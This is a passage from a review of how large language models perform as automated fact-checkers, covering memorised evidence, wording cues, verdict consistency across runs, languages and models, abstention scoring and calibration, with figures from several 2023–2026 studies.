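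Other claims required the models to combine facts. A rumour that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028 was new, but he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30. A model that knows both facts can reject the rumour without having seen any report about it. (Strictly, they show that he could not serve, not that he made no announcement.)

He and colleagues call all such cases contamination because they want to test whether a system can find evidence. The word is misleading when the task is to judge claims, because a model that knows the age limit for senators and applies it to a new rumour is doing part of a fact-checker's job rather than repeating a leaked answer.

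This knowledge also helped when the models could search the web. All six were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the claims whose evidence they could already reproduce, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Three of those four (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) have training cutoffs well before the claims appeared, so they could not have memorised these fact-checks. Some of the gap may exist because claims about well-documented facts are easier to judge in general.

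### A drop on balanced claims

The clearest evidence of a drop comes from *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 25,000 claims from professional fact-checks, many with pictures or videos. Each quarter from early 2020 to early 2026 has 1,000 claims, half sound and half false or misleading, so a growing share of false claims can't obscure a loss of knowledge.

The models rate each claim from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact), and the main measure is the mean squared error:

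mean squared error = sum of (model's rating − reference rating)² ÷ number of claims

Choosing the wrong end of the scale costs 4 points, while always answering 0, for "not enough information", gives an error of about 1.

Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models without search on 100 claims from each quarter. Every model's error increased after its own cutoff, from about 0.6 to more than 0.8 on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. Error also increased on claims without pictures or videos. The models' cutoffs differ by up to about two years, so a general change in the claims probably doesn't explain the increase.

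This suggests that recent models use stored information about the claims they judge, and that tests on old claims overstate how well these models would do on new ones. Rothermel and colleagues take the increase as evidence that models had stored claims together with their verdicts. But a model that had learned about the events and never seen a fact-check would show the same increase.

Errors on new claims were also larger when the claims were sound than when they were compromised. On claims from the first quarter of 2026, after all the models' cutoffs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 1.21 on sound claims and 0.05 on compromised ones. GPT-5.2's errors were 1.18 and 0.24. These models apparently tended to assume a claim was false when they lacked the relevant facts.

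That tendency may explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to He and colleagues, *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy declined after the cutoff only for true claims. If a model answers "false" whenever it doesn't recognise a claim, the only unfamiliar claims it gets wrong are the true ones. In a collection where 85% of the claims are false, these errors would barely affect overall accuracy.

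### What a classifier can learn from the wording

Researchers can measure how well a claim's wording alone predicts its label by training a simple classifier on claims and their labels, with no evidence. Usmanova and colleagues used logistic regression, which here assigns each word a weight for each label and adds up the weights of the words in a claim. The classifier has no store of facts, so it can only learn, for example, that claims with certain words were usually refuted in the training set.

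The classifier correctly judged 55.2% of claims in AVeriTeC and 60.2% in ClimateCheck, a collection of social-media claims about climate science. Always answering "refuted" would probably have been more accurate on AVeriTeC, where nearly 60% of the training claims are refuted. Usmanova and colleagues had set the classifier to give rare labels extra weight, which tends to lower accuracy but raise macro F1.

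Macro F1 is therefore the better measure. The classifier scored 0.371 on AVeriTeC, compared with 0.233 for random guessing, and 0.595 on ClimateCheck, compared with 0.328. The wording of a claim carries some information about its label in AVeriTeC and a great deal in ClimateCheck, so 60% accuracy on ClimateCheck does not by itself show that a system knows anything about the climate.

This finding about the datasets doesn't show that large language models use the same cues. The logistic regression classifier was trained on 2,559 labelled ClimateCheck claims, while Usmanova and colleagues gave the language models no examples. On a small sample of 55 ClimateCheck claims, closed-book Claude Opus 4.8 reached a macro F1 of 0.603, almost the same as the classifier's, but two systems can reach the same score by different means. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude's macro F1 was 0.690, far above the classifier's.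 The kind of word patterns that logistic regression can find are unlikely to explain that lead, but remembered verdicts could, because AVeriTeC's claims are several years old.

LIAR-New allows a more direct comparison. Three annotators sorted its claims by whether the text contained enough context to judge them. "Possible" claims were clear on their own, "Hard" claims lacked important context, and "Impossible" claims either lacked context that nobody could fill in, such as which senator had spoken, or said nothing that could be checked. Pelrine and colleagues compared GPT-4 with RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model that they trained on LIAR's claims and labels.

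| LIAR-New claims | Number | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 F1 | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | 91.0% | 0.737 | 79.4% | 0.573 |
| Hard | 581 | 74.0% | 0.688 | 63.9% | 0.609 |
| Impossible | 449 | 71.0% | 0.585 | 83.6% | 0.715 |

RoBERTa did best on the Impossible claims, which nobody could judge from the text, so it must have been using patterns in which claims PolitiFact checks and how it rates them. GPT-4 did best on the clear claims and worst on the Impossible ones, as expected if it mainly uses facts. The same holds for the F1 scores, so differences in the share of false claims between groups probably don't explain the results. Still, GPT-4's F1 of 0.585 on Impossible claims is higher than it could get by giving every claim the same answer. When Pelrine and colleagues examined a sample of its explanations, the correct ones seemed to involve general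 information, an assumption that the claim was about the United States, or luck.

Saju and colleagues found another possible sign that models rely on cues. All five models they tested were more accurate on claims worded as opinions than on claims worded as facts. GPT-4o scored 78.8% on opinions and 64.8% on facts. The researchers suggest that models respond to tone and plausibility, but the categories make this hard to establish. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims, and one that it classified as an opinion was that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and was therefore made in a laboratory. Many models' training data will have included debunkings of that rumour. If the opinion category contains many famous falsehoods, memory of such debunkings would produce the same gap.

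A classifier trained on wording could use little in the television licence claim except words such as "free", "lifetime" and "exemption". If those words appeared mostly in refuted training claims, it would correctly label the claim "refuted". It would probably give the same label even if someone rewrote the claim to describe the real rule.

### Changing the claim or removing the speaker

A more direct test changes a claim just enough to reverse its truth. The verdict should change if the model is drawing on the relevant facts, but not if it is relying on the claim's topic or general style. The ideal experiment would give a closed-book model many pairs of original and altered claims and count how often it judges both correctly.

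*VeriTaS* comes closest, for a practical reason. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks that Rothermel and colleagues gathered were of fully sound claims, so they had language models correct false claims to produce more sound ones. They kept the original pictures and videos, and discarded corrected claims that seemed too specific or not worth sharing.

Models could recognise such corrections by their style. Rothermel and colleagues checked this by comparing 147 claims that were sound from the start with 300 corrected ones. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 71.4% of the originally sound claims and 66.3% of the corrected ones, and Gemini 3 Pro 88.4% and 83.7%. The corrected claims were slightly harder by this measure, so their style didn't obviously help the models. However, GPT-5.2's squared error was lower on the corrected claims, so a small advantage is still possible. The comparison didn't pair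 each false claim with its own correction, so it doesn't measure how often an edit changed a model's verdict.

Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro put 81.1% of claims from early 2026 in the right category. Only half of the claims were compromised, so a habit of answering "false" would have scored about 50% and can't explain this result. The claims were newer than the model's training data, so it must have used older facts, a sense of what is plausible, or details of the wording. Its error was similar on claims without pictures or videos.

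The evidence about speakers' names is less direct. Quelle and Bovet gave GPT-4 the speaker and date, while Pelrine and colleagues gave it neither. If GPT-4 had been as accurate on each label in LIAR-New as it was in Quelle and Bovet's test, it would have scored 82.8%, close to the 81.2% it actually scored. Names and dates may add little to overall accuracy. However, the two tests used different claims and only one let GPT-4 answer "uncertain", so several effects may have cancelled out. A better experiment would test the same claims with the real name, no name and a false name. AlDahoul and Zaki found that a note about a poster's earlier false posts makes models more suspicious, which is a reason to expect names to have at least some effect.

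The television licence claim shows what such experiments would need to include. The table lists predicted verdicts, not test results, for four versions of the claim under each way of answering.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdict | Remembers that the rumour is false | Knows the licence rules | Responds to cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-60s can claim a free lifetime exemption | false | false | false | false |
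| Over-75s can claim a free lifetime exemption | false | false | false | false |
| Over-75s who receive Pension Credit can get a free licence | true | probably false | true | probably false |
| The BBC says that over-60s can claim a free lifetime exemption | false | false | false | possibly true |

Changing only the age from 60 to 75 doesn't make the claim true, because the benefit requirement is still missing, so an automatic edit would produce a wrong reference verdict. The third version best tests whether a model knows the rules. The fourth tests whether a trusted name can lead a model to ignore the facts, although a strict fact-checker would also have to check whether the BBC had said it.

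## Whether the same claim gets the same verdict twice

The predictions for the television licence claim were based on the assumption that a model would give the same answer if asked again, but it might not. Consistency is how often a verdict stays the same when it should, and researchers use the word for several comparisons.

| Kind of consistency | What changes between the answers | What stays the same |
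|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | nothing but the occasion | the model, the prompt and the claim |
| Rewording | the words of the claim | its meaning |
| Translation | the language of the claim | its meaning |
| Similar claims | the claim itself | the fact, or the lack of evidence, that should settle both claims |
| Different models | the model | the prompt and the claim |

A reworded or translated claim goes to the model in a separate run, so some verdicts would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. To isolate the effect of rewording or translation, a researcher also has to run the original claim twice and compare the two rates of change.

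Measured consistency also depends on the choice of labels. A model that alternates between True and Mostly True is inconsistent on PolitiFact's six labels but consistent on a true/false scale. If abstention counts as an answer, a model that always replies "not enough information" is also perfectly consistent.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

Suppose that a model has a probability p of judging a particular claim correctly on a true/false scale, and that its runs are independent. Two runs agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Averaging over all the claims gives:

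accuracy = mean of p

agreement between two runs = mean of [p² + (1 − p)²]

If a single run judges a claim correctly with probability p, the majority verdict of three runs is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to three imaginary models with the same accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement between two runs | Accuracy of a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 75% of claims, always wrong on the rest | 75% | 100% | 75% |
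| p = 0.9 on 80% of claims, p = 0.15 on the rest | 75% | 80.5% | 79% |
| p = 0.75 on every claim | 75% | 62.5% | 84% |

A perfectly consistent model can therefore be wrong about a quarter of claims, and repeating the question will never reveal which ones. Voting helps only with errors that vary from run to run. It lowers accuracy on a claim that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time on a single run, a majority vote of three runs is right only 35% of the time.

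Consistency figures also depend on the number of runs. With two labels, a model that has a 75% chance of judging each claim correctly gives the same verdict in two runs 62.5% of the time, but in all three runs only 44% of the time. With more than two labels, two wrong verdicts can differ from each other, which lowers agreement further.

### Repeated runs

In an early trial of ChatGPT in May 2023, PolitiFact reporter Abels used a free account to ask two questions about each of 40 claims. Asking the same question twice sometimes produced two different ratings. The phrasing and order of the questions also affected the answers. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, called the chatbot "wildly inconsistent". Abels did not report how often a rating changed.

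Recent models can be much more consistent. AlDahoul and Zaki submitted their closed-book prompts to three Claude models twice, and 96 to 97% of the true-or-false verdicts were the same. Most of these prompts also described the person who had posted the claim. One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.63 when given the claims alone. A model with a 63% chance of being right on each claim would give the same verdict twice only 53% of the time, so Haiku must have made mostly the same errors both times. If the runs were independent, even a vote over very many runs could have raised these models' accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

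A model's verdict on a claim can change even when the prompt includes evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and from two collections written from Wikipedia articles. They set the temperature to zero, which minimizes chance in the choice of each word, and sent the model identical requests, including the evidence, twice.

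The model changed its verdict between the two runs on 20 of the 293 claims, or 7%. On 11 of those, a right answer became wrong or a wrong one became right. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the number of right answers changed by only one in each of the three collections. Comparing only the accuracy of the two runs would miss most of the changed verdicts.

The variation was also irregular. Two consecutive runs on 714 other claims produced identical replies. In another test on the original 293 claims, two runs matched exactly, but 32 of their verdicts differed from those of an earlier run with identical requests. Pavlíček and colleagues suspect that the server's reuse of stored work from previous prompts contributed, but they didn't isolate the cause. Two matching runs in a row are therefore weak evidence that a later run will match too.

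The order of the evidence can also change the verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave the same Qwen model 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with gold evidence mixed with passages about other claims. They ran each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time. All five verdicts matched on 200 of the 300 claims.

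In this experiment, a single reading was also compared with the majority verdict of five. The single reading was right on 186 claims (62%) and the majority verdict on 196 (65%), a gain of 3.3 points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). If each reading had independently had a 62% chance of being right on every claim, all five verdicts would have matched on no more than about 30 claims, and the majority would have been right on at least 215. The model's verdicts matched far more often than that, and voting helped far less, because the model repeated many of its errors in all five readings.

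In an earlier test on 100 claims with retrieved web pages, Pavlíček and colleagues found no benefit from voting. A single verdict was right on 50 claims, and a vote over eight verdicts was right on 48. Reordering the passages changed ten verdicts between right and wrong, six in one direction and four in the other.

### Rewording and similar claims

A clean test of rewording changes only the claim's wording. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes such a test for scientific claims, in which a language model rewrites a claim and the verifier judges both versions against the same table or figure. It is difficult to ensure that the rewrite keeps the claim's meaning. If it accidentally makes a false claim true, the verifier should change its verdict.

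PolitiFact's trial included two similar claims. One was that Kamala Harris, then the vice president, had called American churches "propaganda centers". The other was that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member of Congress, had said the Bible was written in English because Jesus loved the United States most. PolitiFact had rated both claims False because it found no evidence that either woman had said what was attributed to her. ChatGPT found no record of either quotation, but it called the claim about Harris "categorically" false and declined to rate the one about Greene.

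Political bias might explain the difference, or the training data may have contained more about one rumour than the other. The training cutoff doesn't obviously explain it, since PolitiFact had published both fact-checks before September 2021. Abels had also seen ratings change when she repeated a question, so the difference could be due to chance. Telling these explanations apart would require testing many such pairs and running each claim several times.

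Fact-checkers often rate a quotation attributed to a public figure as false if they can find no record of it. A model that does the same for one politician but abstains on an equally unrecorded quotation from another is using two standards, even if it never calls a false claim true.

For the *Consistency AI* benchmark, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers were across users, not whether models repeated their verdicts on the same claim. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeated every request with descriptions of 100 different users, and compared the answers using embeddings. The average similarity score was 0.87, where 1 means the closest possible match, and models ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Answers varied most on the job market and least on the leaders of the G7 countries.

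These scores don't show how often a verdict changes, because the models gave no verdicts. They don't measure truth either, and two sentences that contradict each other can have similar embeddings. A lower score isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can give two users different facts that are all correct. Banyas and colleagues also left each model's temperature at its default, so some of the variation would probably have appeared even if the same user had asked twice.

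### Translation

Quelle and Bovet ran their multilingual experiment with GPT-3.5 only. They used fact-checks collected by Data Commons, a Google project that gathers public data, and converted the many rating scales to four labels from False to True. They took up to 500 claims in each of 14 languages, including English, and translated the non-English claims into English with Google Translate. GPT-3.5 then judged the originals and the translations, once from memory and once with Google search. The researchers removed the fact-checking sites in their collection from the search results.

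GPT-3.5 usually scored higher on claims translated into English than on the originals. With the 13 languages weighted equally, its average F1 from memory was about 66 out of 100 for the translations and 52 for the originals, a gap of 13.7 points. With search, the averages were about 65 and 53, a gap of 12.2 points.

The table shows the gap for each language. A positive number means GPT-3.5 scored higher on the English translations than on the originals.

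| Original language | Claims | F1 gap, closed-book | F1 gap, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 500 | 39.8 | 7.2 |
| Farsi | 259 | 35.7 | 20.6 |
| Azerbaijani | 98 | 26.6 | 10.2 |
| Chinese | 174 | 25.7 | 16.5 |
| Indonesian | 500 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Portuguese | 500 | 12.7 | −4.8 |
| Italian | 427 | 1.2 | −5.4 |
| Thai | 69 | −16.0 | −11.0 |
| Spanish | 500 | 8.2 | 16.7 |
| Tamil | 500 | 16.1 | 28.1 |
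| Hebrew | 287 | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| French | 166 | 3.3 | 23.5 |
| Turkish | 500 | 1.7 | 23.5 |
| Average | | 13.7 | 12.2 |

The average changed little, but the results for individual languages moved a lot in both directions. Search nearly closed the gap for Telugu and more than halved it for Azerbaijani, but it opened gaps of more than 20 points for French and Turkish, where there had been almost none. For Portuguese and Italian, the originals overtook the translations.

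The result also depends on the measure. Averaging accuracy instead of F1 gives a gap of 9.2 points from memory and 5.7 with search, so search appears to help more than it does under F1. For Hebrew claims with search, accuracy was higher for the originals than for the translations (86% versus 74%), but F1 was lower (34 versus 64). GPT-3.5 was probably answering "false" to nearly all the Hebrew originals, which produces high accuracy when most of the claims are false.

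These scores don't measure consistency directly, because a score for each version doesn't show how many claims received two different verdicts. A large difference in accuracy does set a minimum for that number. From memory, GPT-3.5 judged 60% of the Telugu claims correctly in translation and 27% in the original, so if both scores cover all the claims, its verdict must have changed on at least a third of them. With search, it scored about 83% on both versions. They could have received the same verdict almost every time, or different verdicts on as many as about a third of the claims.

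Machine translation can change a claim's meaning, which would affect both conditions. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models.

### Different models

A much-discussed 2026 result on disagreement between models comes from Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform. Its chief executive published *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) in May. A revised study with new claims and newer models (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) followed in August, with two students as additional authors. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is not a dependable fact-checker, but it published the verdicts for each claim, so outsiders can check the counts.

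Both studies used about 1,000 recent claims from Lenz's users, after the company's software had rewritten each one in neutral language. Each model judged each claim once. Neither study had reference verdicts, so neither can show which model was right.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with web search | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Labels | 4 | 5 |
| Claims on which all five systems agreed | 33% | 37% |
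| Claims with verdicts two or more labels apart | 34% | 23% |
| Claims that one system called True and another False | 21% | 3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 | 0.77 |

In August, the five models failed to agree unanimously on 63% of claims, but the disagreement was often small. On 40% of all claims, the furthest-apart verdicts were adjacent on the scale, such as True and Mostly True. Unanimity among five models is also a strict test. Averaged over all pairs, two models chose the same label 63.5% of the time.

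Much of the disagreement came from how often each model used the middle of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered plain True or False on 83% of claims, while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research did so on 43%. These two agreed least often, on 49% of claims, whereas Gemini and Grok 4.5 agreed on 76%. When at least three models chose True, the verdict was unanimous 54% of the time, compared with 5% when at least three chose Mostly True.

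The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of answers. On the 451 claims where all five models were that confident, they still disagreed on 36%, though they were two or more labels apart on only 3%.

Jordanov and colleagues argue that disagreement sets a minimum on error, because at most one label can be correct. Their counts allow a more exact version of this argument. All five models agreed on 365 claims, four agreed on 246, three on 274, and at most two on 112. Even if the most popular verdict were always the right one, the models' average accuracy could be no higher than:

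(5 × 365 + 4 × 246 + 3 × 274 + 2 × 112) ÷ (5 × 997) ≈ 77%

This limit applies to exact labels. Human fact-checkers also disagree about neighbouring labels, so some of these errors would be matters of judgement. Agreement among the models doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since all five can make the same mistake.

Two details complicate the comparison. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer on 145 claims, and the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 for those, so one of the five sets of answers comes from two models. They also tried to keep Lenz's website out of the search results, but ten answers cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim in question.

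### Whether evidence makes verdicts more consistent

There is very little evidence that retrieval makes verdicts more consistent, and some results suggest the opposite. The improvement between the May and August Lenz studies may not be an effect of search. Only two systems could search in May and all five could in August, but the claims, models and labels also changed. The models also reasoned before answering in August, whereas in May they had to reply with a single label. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures.

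The May study allows a better comparison because it tested Gemini 3 Pro both with and without search. The two versions gave the same label on 75% of claims. With search, Gemini's agreement with Sonar Pro, which also searched the web, rose from 53% to 58%. Its agreement with GPT-5.4 fell from 65% to 60%, and its agreement with Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 53%; both of those models answered from memory. Search may therefore increase agreement among models that use it, but this evidence comes from one model and a difference of five percentage points. Jordanov didn't repeat the runs, so some of the changed labels may be due to chance.

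*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, August 2026) reports repeated runs on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real scientific study. The models judged each claim from memory, with the full text of the study, or with selected passages from it. When they had evidence, they received either a short prompt or a detailed one that explained how to compare the claim with the study.

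The researchers ran each test three times and counted a claim as consistent if all three verdicts matched, which is stricter than requiring two runs to agree. The first figure in each table cell is the share of consistent claims, and the figure in brackets is the share of verdicts that correctly called the claim incorrect.

| Evidence and prompt | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
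|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 100% (82%) | 79% (85%) | 86% (77%) | 88% (79%) |
| Full study, short prompt | 81% (40%) | 71% (33%) | 88% (20%) | no result |
| Full study, detailed prompt | 86% (73%) | 73% (75%) | 100% (45%) | one run only (76%) |
| Selected passages, short prompt | 80% (32%) | 77% (42%) | 95% (35%) | no result |
| Selected passages, detailed prompt | 87% (77%) | 95% (69%) | 98% (48%) | 94% (67%) |

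In every condition, evidence made Qwen less consistent and Claude Opus more consistent. GPT-5 became more consistent only with selected passages and the detailed prompt, where the number of claims it judged consistently rose from 66 to 80. Consistency was higher with evidence than from memory in 6 of the 13 possible comparisons and lower in 7. A single claim changes the result by 1.2 percentage points, so the smallest differences are not meaningful.

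Accuracy, however, fell in every condition with evidence. With the full study and the detailed prompt, Claude Opus was more consistent than it was without evidence and gave the same verdict in all three runs, but only 45% of its verdicts were correct.

That loss of accuracy may not occur in ordinary fact-checking. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that tends to reject health claims would do well from memory. The evidence was the study that the claim misrepresents, which can look like support to a reader who misses the distortion. The prompts with evidence also asked whether the claim represented the study faithfully, so adding evidence may also have changed the task.

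The experiment also leaves out search, the part of retrieval that could reduce consistency most. Ghafoor and colleagues gave the model the same text in all three runs, whereas a system that writes its own queries may find different pages each time. This can make verdicts less consistent even as accuracy improves greatly. Suppose a model always gets a claim wrong from memory, but its search finds the decisive page nine times out of ten. If it is right whenever it finds the page and wrong otherwise, search raises its accuracy on that claim from 0 to 90% but lowers agreement between two runs from 100% to 82%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that searches when a model seems certain but its reasoning is inconsistent. If the model's wrong reasoning never varied, that system would not run the search this claim needs.

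## When a model says it does not know

A system that searches only when a model seems unsure needs a reliable sign that the model does not know the answer. The clearest sign is abstention, an answer such as "uncertain" or "not enough information" instead of a verdict. Abstaining is sometimes the best response, but it complicates scoring because a model can raise its accuracy by declining hard cases.

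### Counting the claims a model declines

Suppose that a model receives 100 claims, gives a verdict on 40 of them and gets 34 of those right. Three measures describe the result:

coverage = claims with a verdict ÷ all claims = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%

selective accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ claims with a verdict = 34 ÷ 40 = 85%

accuracy over all claims = correct verdicts ÷ all claims = 34 ÷ 100 = 34%

A paper that reported only the 85% would make this cautious model look better than a model that answered all 100 claims and got 70 right. The better choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct verdict earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses c points, the cautious model scores 34 − 6c and the other scores 70 − 30c. The cautious model scores higher only if c is greater than 1.5.

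Accuracy over all claims is biased the other way because it rewards guessing. On a true/false scale, tossing a coin for the 60 declined claims would raise the cautious model's score to about 64% without adding any knowledge. To compare the two models' judgement, a researcher would have to score both on the 40 claims the cautious model answered, which may well be the easy ones.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models judged 5,000 fact-checked claims in 47 languages from memory. Annotators counted only unequivocal answers as verdicts, so "probably false" was an abstention. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a verdict 27% of the time, and 81% of those verdicts were correct. The smallest Llama 2 model gave a verdict 82% of the time, and 63% of those were correct. GPT-4 therefore judged about 22% of all the Portuguese claims correctly, while the much weaker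 Llama model judged about 52% correctly.

The researchers also report "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts every abstention as a success. By that measure GPT-4 scores about 95% and Llama about 70%, but a model that never gave a verdict would score 100%.

The trade-off between coverage (the share of claims a model judges) and accuracy varies by model. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave verdicts on 72% of all the claims and was right on 84% of those, or about 60% of the total. GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of the claims it judged, but it judged fewer than 40% of the total.

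Accounting for the share of claims each model answered also changes the ranking in the 30-language test by Saju and colleagues. If all five models' accuracy figures cover only the claims they answered, GPT-3.5 judged the most claims correctly, about 58% of the collection, and GPT-4o came third.

Caution is harder to score on AVeriTeC, where "not enough information" can be the correct label. In the gold-evidence experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model chose a different label for 203 of 300 claims and was right on 75% of those. A 27-billion-parameter version did so for only 146 claims and was right on 81%. But across all 300 claims, the smaller model was right on 186 and the larger on 156.

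One claim was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the incident and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the larger one answered "not enough information". The larger model was arguably following its instructions more closely, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. The researchers had also developed that prompt with the smaller model.

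The models then received only passages written for other claims, with the gold evidence removed. The smaller model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and the larger on 21. Both were much more cautious than before, so they responded to the missing evidence. Most of the remaining verdicts matched the reference verdict, perhaps because the models remembered the facts or because some of the passages were relevant.

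### Calibration and overconfidence

Many systems attach a confidence score to each verdict. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence)

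Suppose the cautious model gave 20 of its 40 verdicts with 95% confidence and got 18 right, and gave the other 20 with 75% confidence and got 16 right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 85%. But it was 5 points overconfident in the first group and 5 points underconfident in the second, so its expected calibration error is 0.05.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for deciding when to abstain. A model that reported 85% confidence in every verdict would be perfectly calibrated here, but its scores wouldn't distinguish the six wrong verdicts from the correct ones. AUROC measures how well confidence scores make this distinction. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

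*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared models with people on yes/no questions. People answered 66% of the questions correctly and estimated 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate, but every model in the study was more confident than the people were.

Overconfidence is also common in fact-checking. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were in their verdicts on three sets of claims. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, and the researchers describe the stated confidence as systematically too high.

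Qazi and colleagues argue that small models are overconfident and large ones underconfident, but they measure confidence by coverage, the share of claims on which a model gives a verdict. A model that answers only the quarter of claims it can judge well has low coverage but may be perfectly calibrated. Their case that small models are overconfident is stronger. The smallest Llama 2 model gave verdicts on up to 88% of claims and was right on around 60% of those it answered, while always answering "false" would have been right on 59% of the whole collection.

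Newer models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, at least on another task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, but its average confidence was 43%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to understate their confidence, and fewer than 1 in 200 of their answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. Recognising an author is very different from judging a claim, so these results show only that overconfidence is not inevitable.

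### A fact-checking agent that can abstain

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested whether search tools improve a model's decisions about when to abstain. The system gives GPT-5.4 a web search, two searches of academic papers and a tool for running code. After up to eight rounds, the model answers "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The model decides whether the evidence is sufficient, without a formula or fixed threshold.

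Yang reports coverage, selective accuracy and "standard accuracy", which is accuracy over all claims with "uncertain" counted as wrong. Three further measures use the confidence scores, and lower is better for each:

- Expected calibration error, as defined above, but with abstentions included as wrong answers.
- The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's probability that a claim is true and the correct value of 1 or 0. An abstention counts as a probability of 0.5 and so always costs 0.25.
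- The area under the risk–coverage curve. This ranks the answers from most to least confident and tracks how the error rate changes as less confident answers are added.

The test set has 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, on subjects from mathematics to common misconceptions. Yang compared the agent with three simpler uses of GPT-5.4 that gave a verdict on every claim. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

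| Set-up | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | Calibration error | Brier score | Risk–coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Memory, with step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Agent that can abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

The agent declined to judge six claims, but this did not give it fewer errors than plain web search, which declined none. Each system gave two wrong verdicts. The agent answered 93.7% of the claims (its coverage) and was right on 97.8% of those (its selective accuracy), while plain search was right on 97.9% of all the claims. With only two errors, plain search must have correctly judged at least four of the six claims that the agent declined.

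The scoring explains part of the agent's poor results on the last three measures. The six abstentions alone add 0.016 to its Brier score, which would otherwise be close to that of plain search. The claims were also too easy to test abstention well. GPT-5.4 got 97% of them right from memory, so there were very few errors to avoid, and a difference of one or two claims could be chance.

### Searching only when confidence is low

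Confidence can also determine whether a system searches. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* describes a method that makes this choice separately for each claim.

The method first prompts the model to judge whether the claim is true or false, and uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. It separately adds up the probabilities of words that mean "true" and words that mean "false". The certainty score is the difference between the two totals, so totals of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.8. If the two most probable words stand for the same verdict, the score is 1.

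To test the model's reasoning, the method then asks it for several explanations that assume the claim is true and several that assume it is false. A smaller language model estimates how strongly each explanation in one set contradicts each explanation in the other, and the consistency score is 1 minus the average contradiction. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a well-informed model should mention Canberra under both assumptions, which gives a high score. The score does not measure whether the model gives the same verdict in repeated runs.

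Finally, the method compares both scores with fixed thresholds and picks one of four routes.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | answers from memory |
| High | Low | searches for evidence on the point where two explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Low | Low | runs a longer search, with repeated queries and reviews of the evidence |

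The researchers tested the method on 187 scientific claims from SciFact, on claims from FELMWk that language models had written, and on 190 claims from HoVER that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They compared it with FacTool, Factcheck-GPT, SAFE and FIRE. FIRE is the closest comparison because it also decides when to search, but it relies on the model's confidence as expressed in words.

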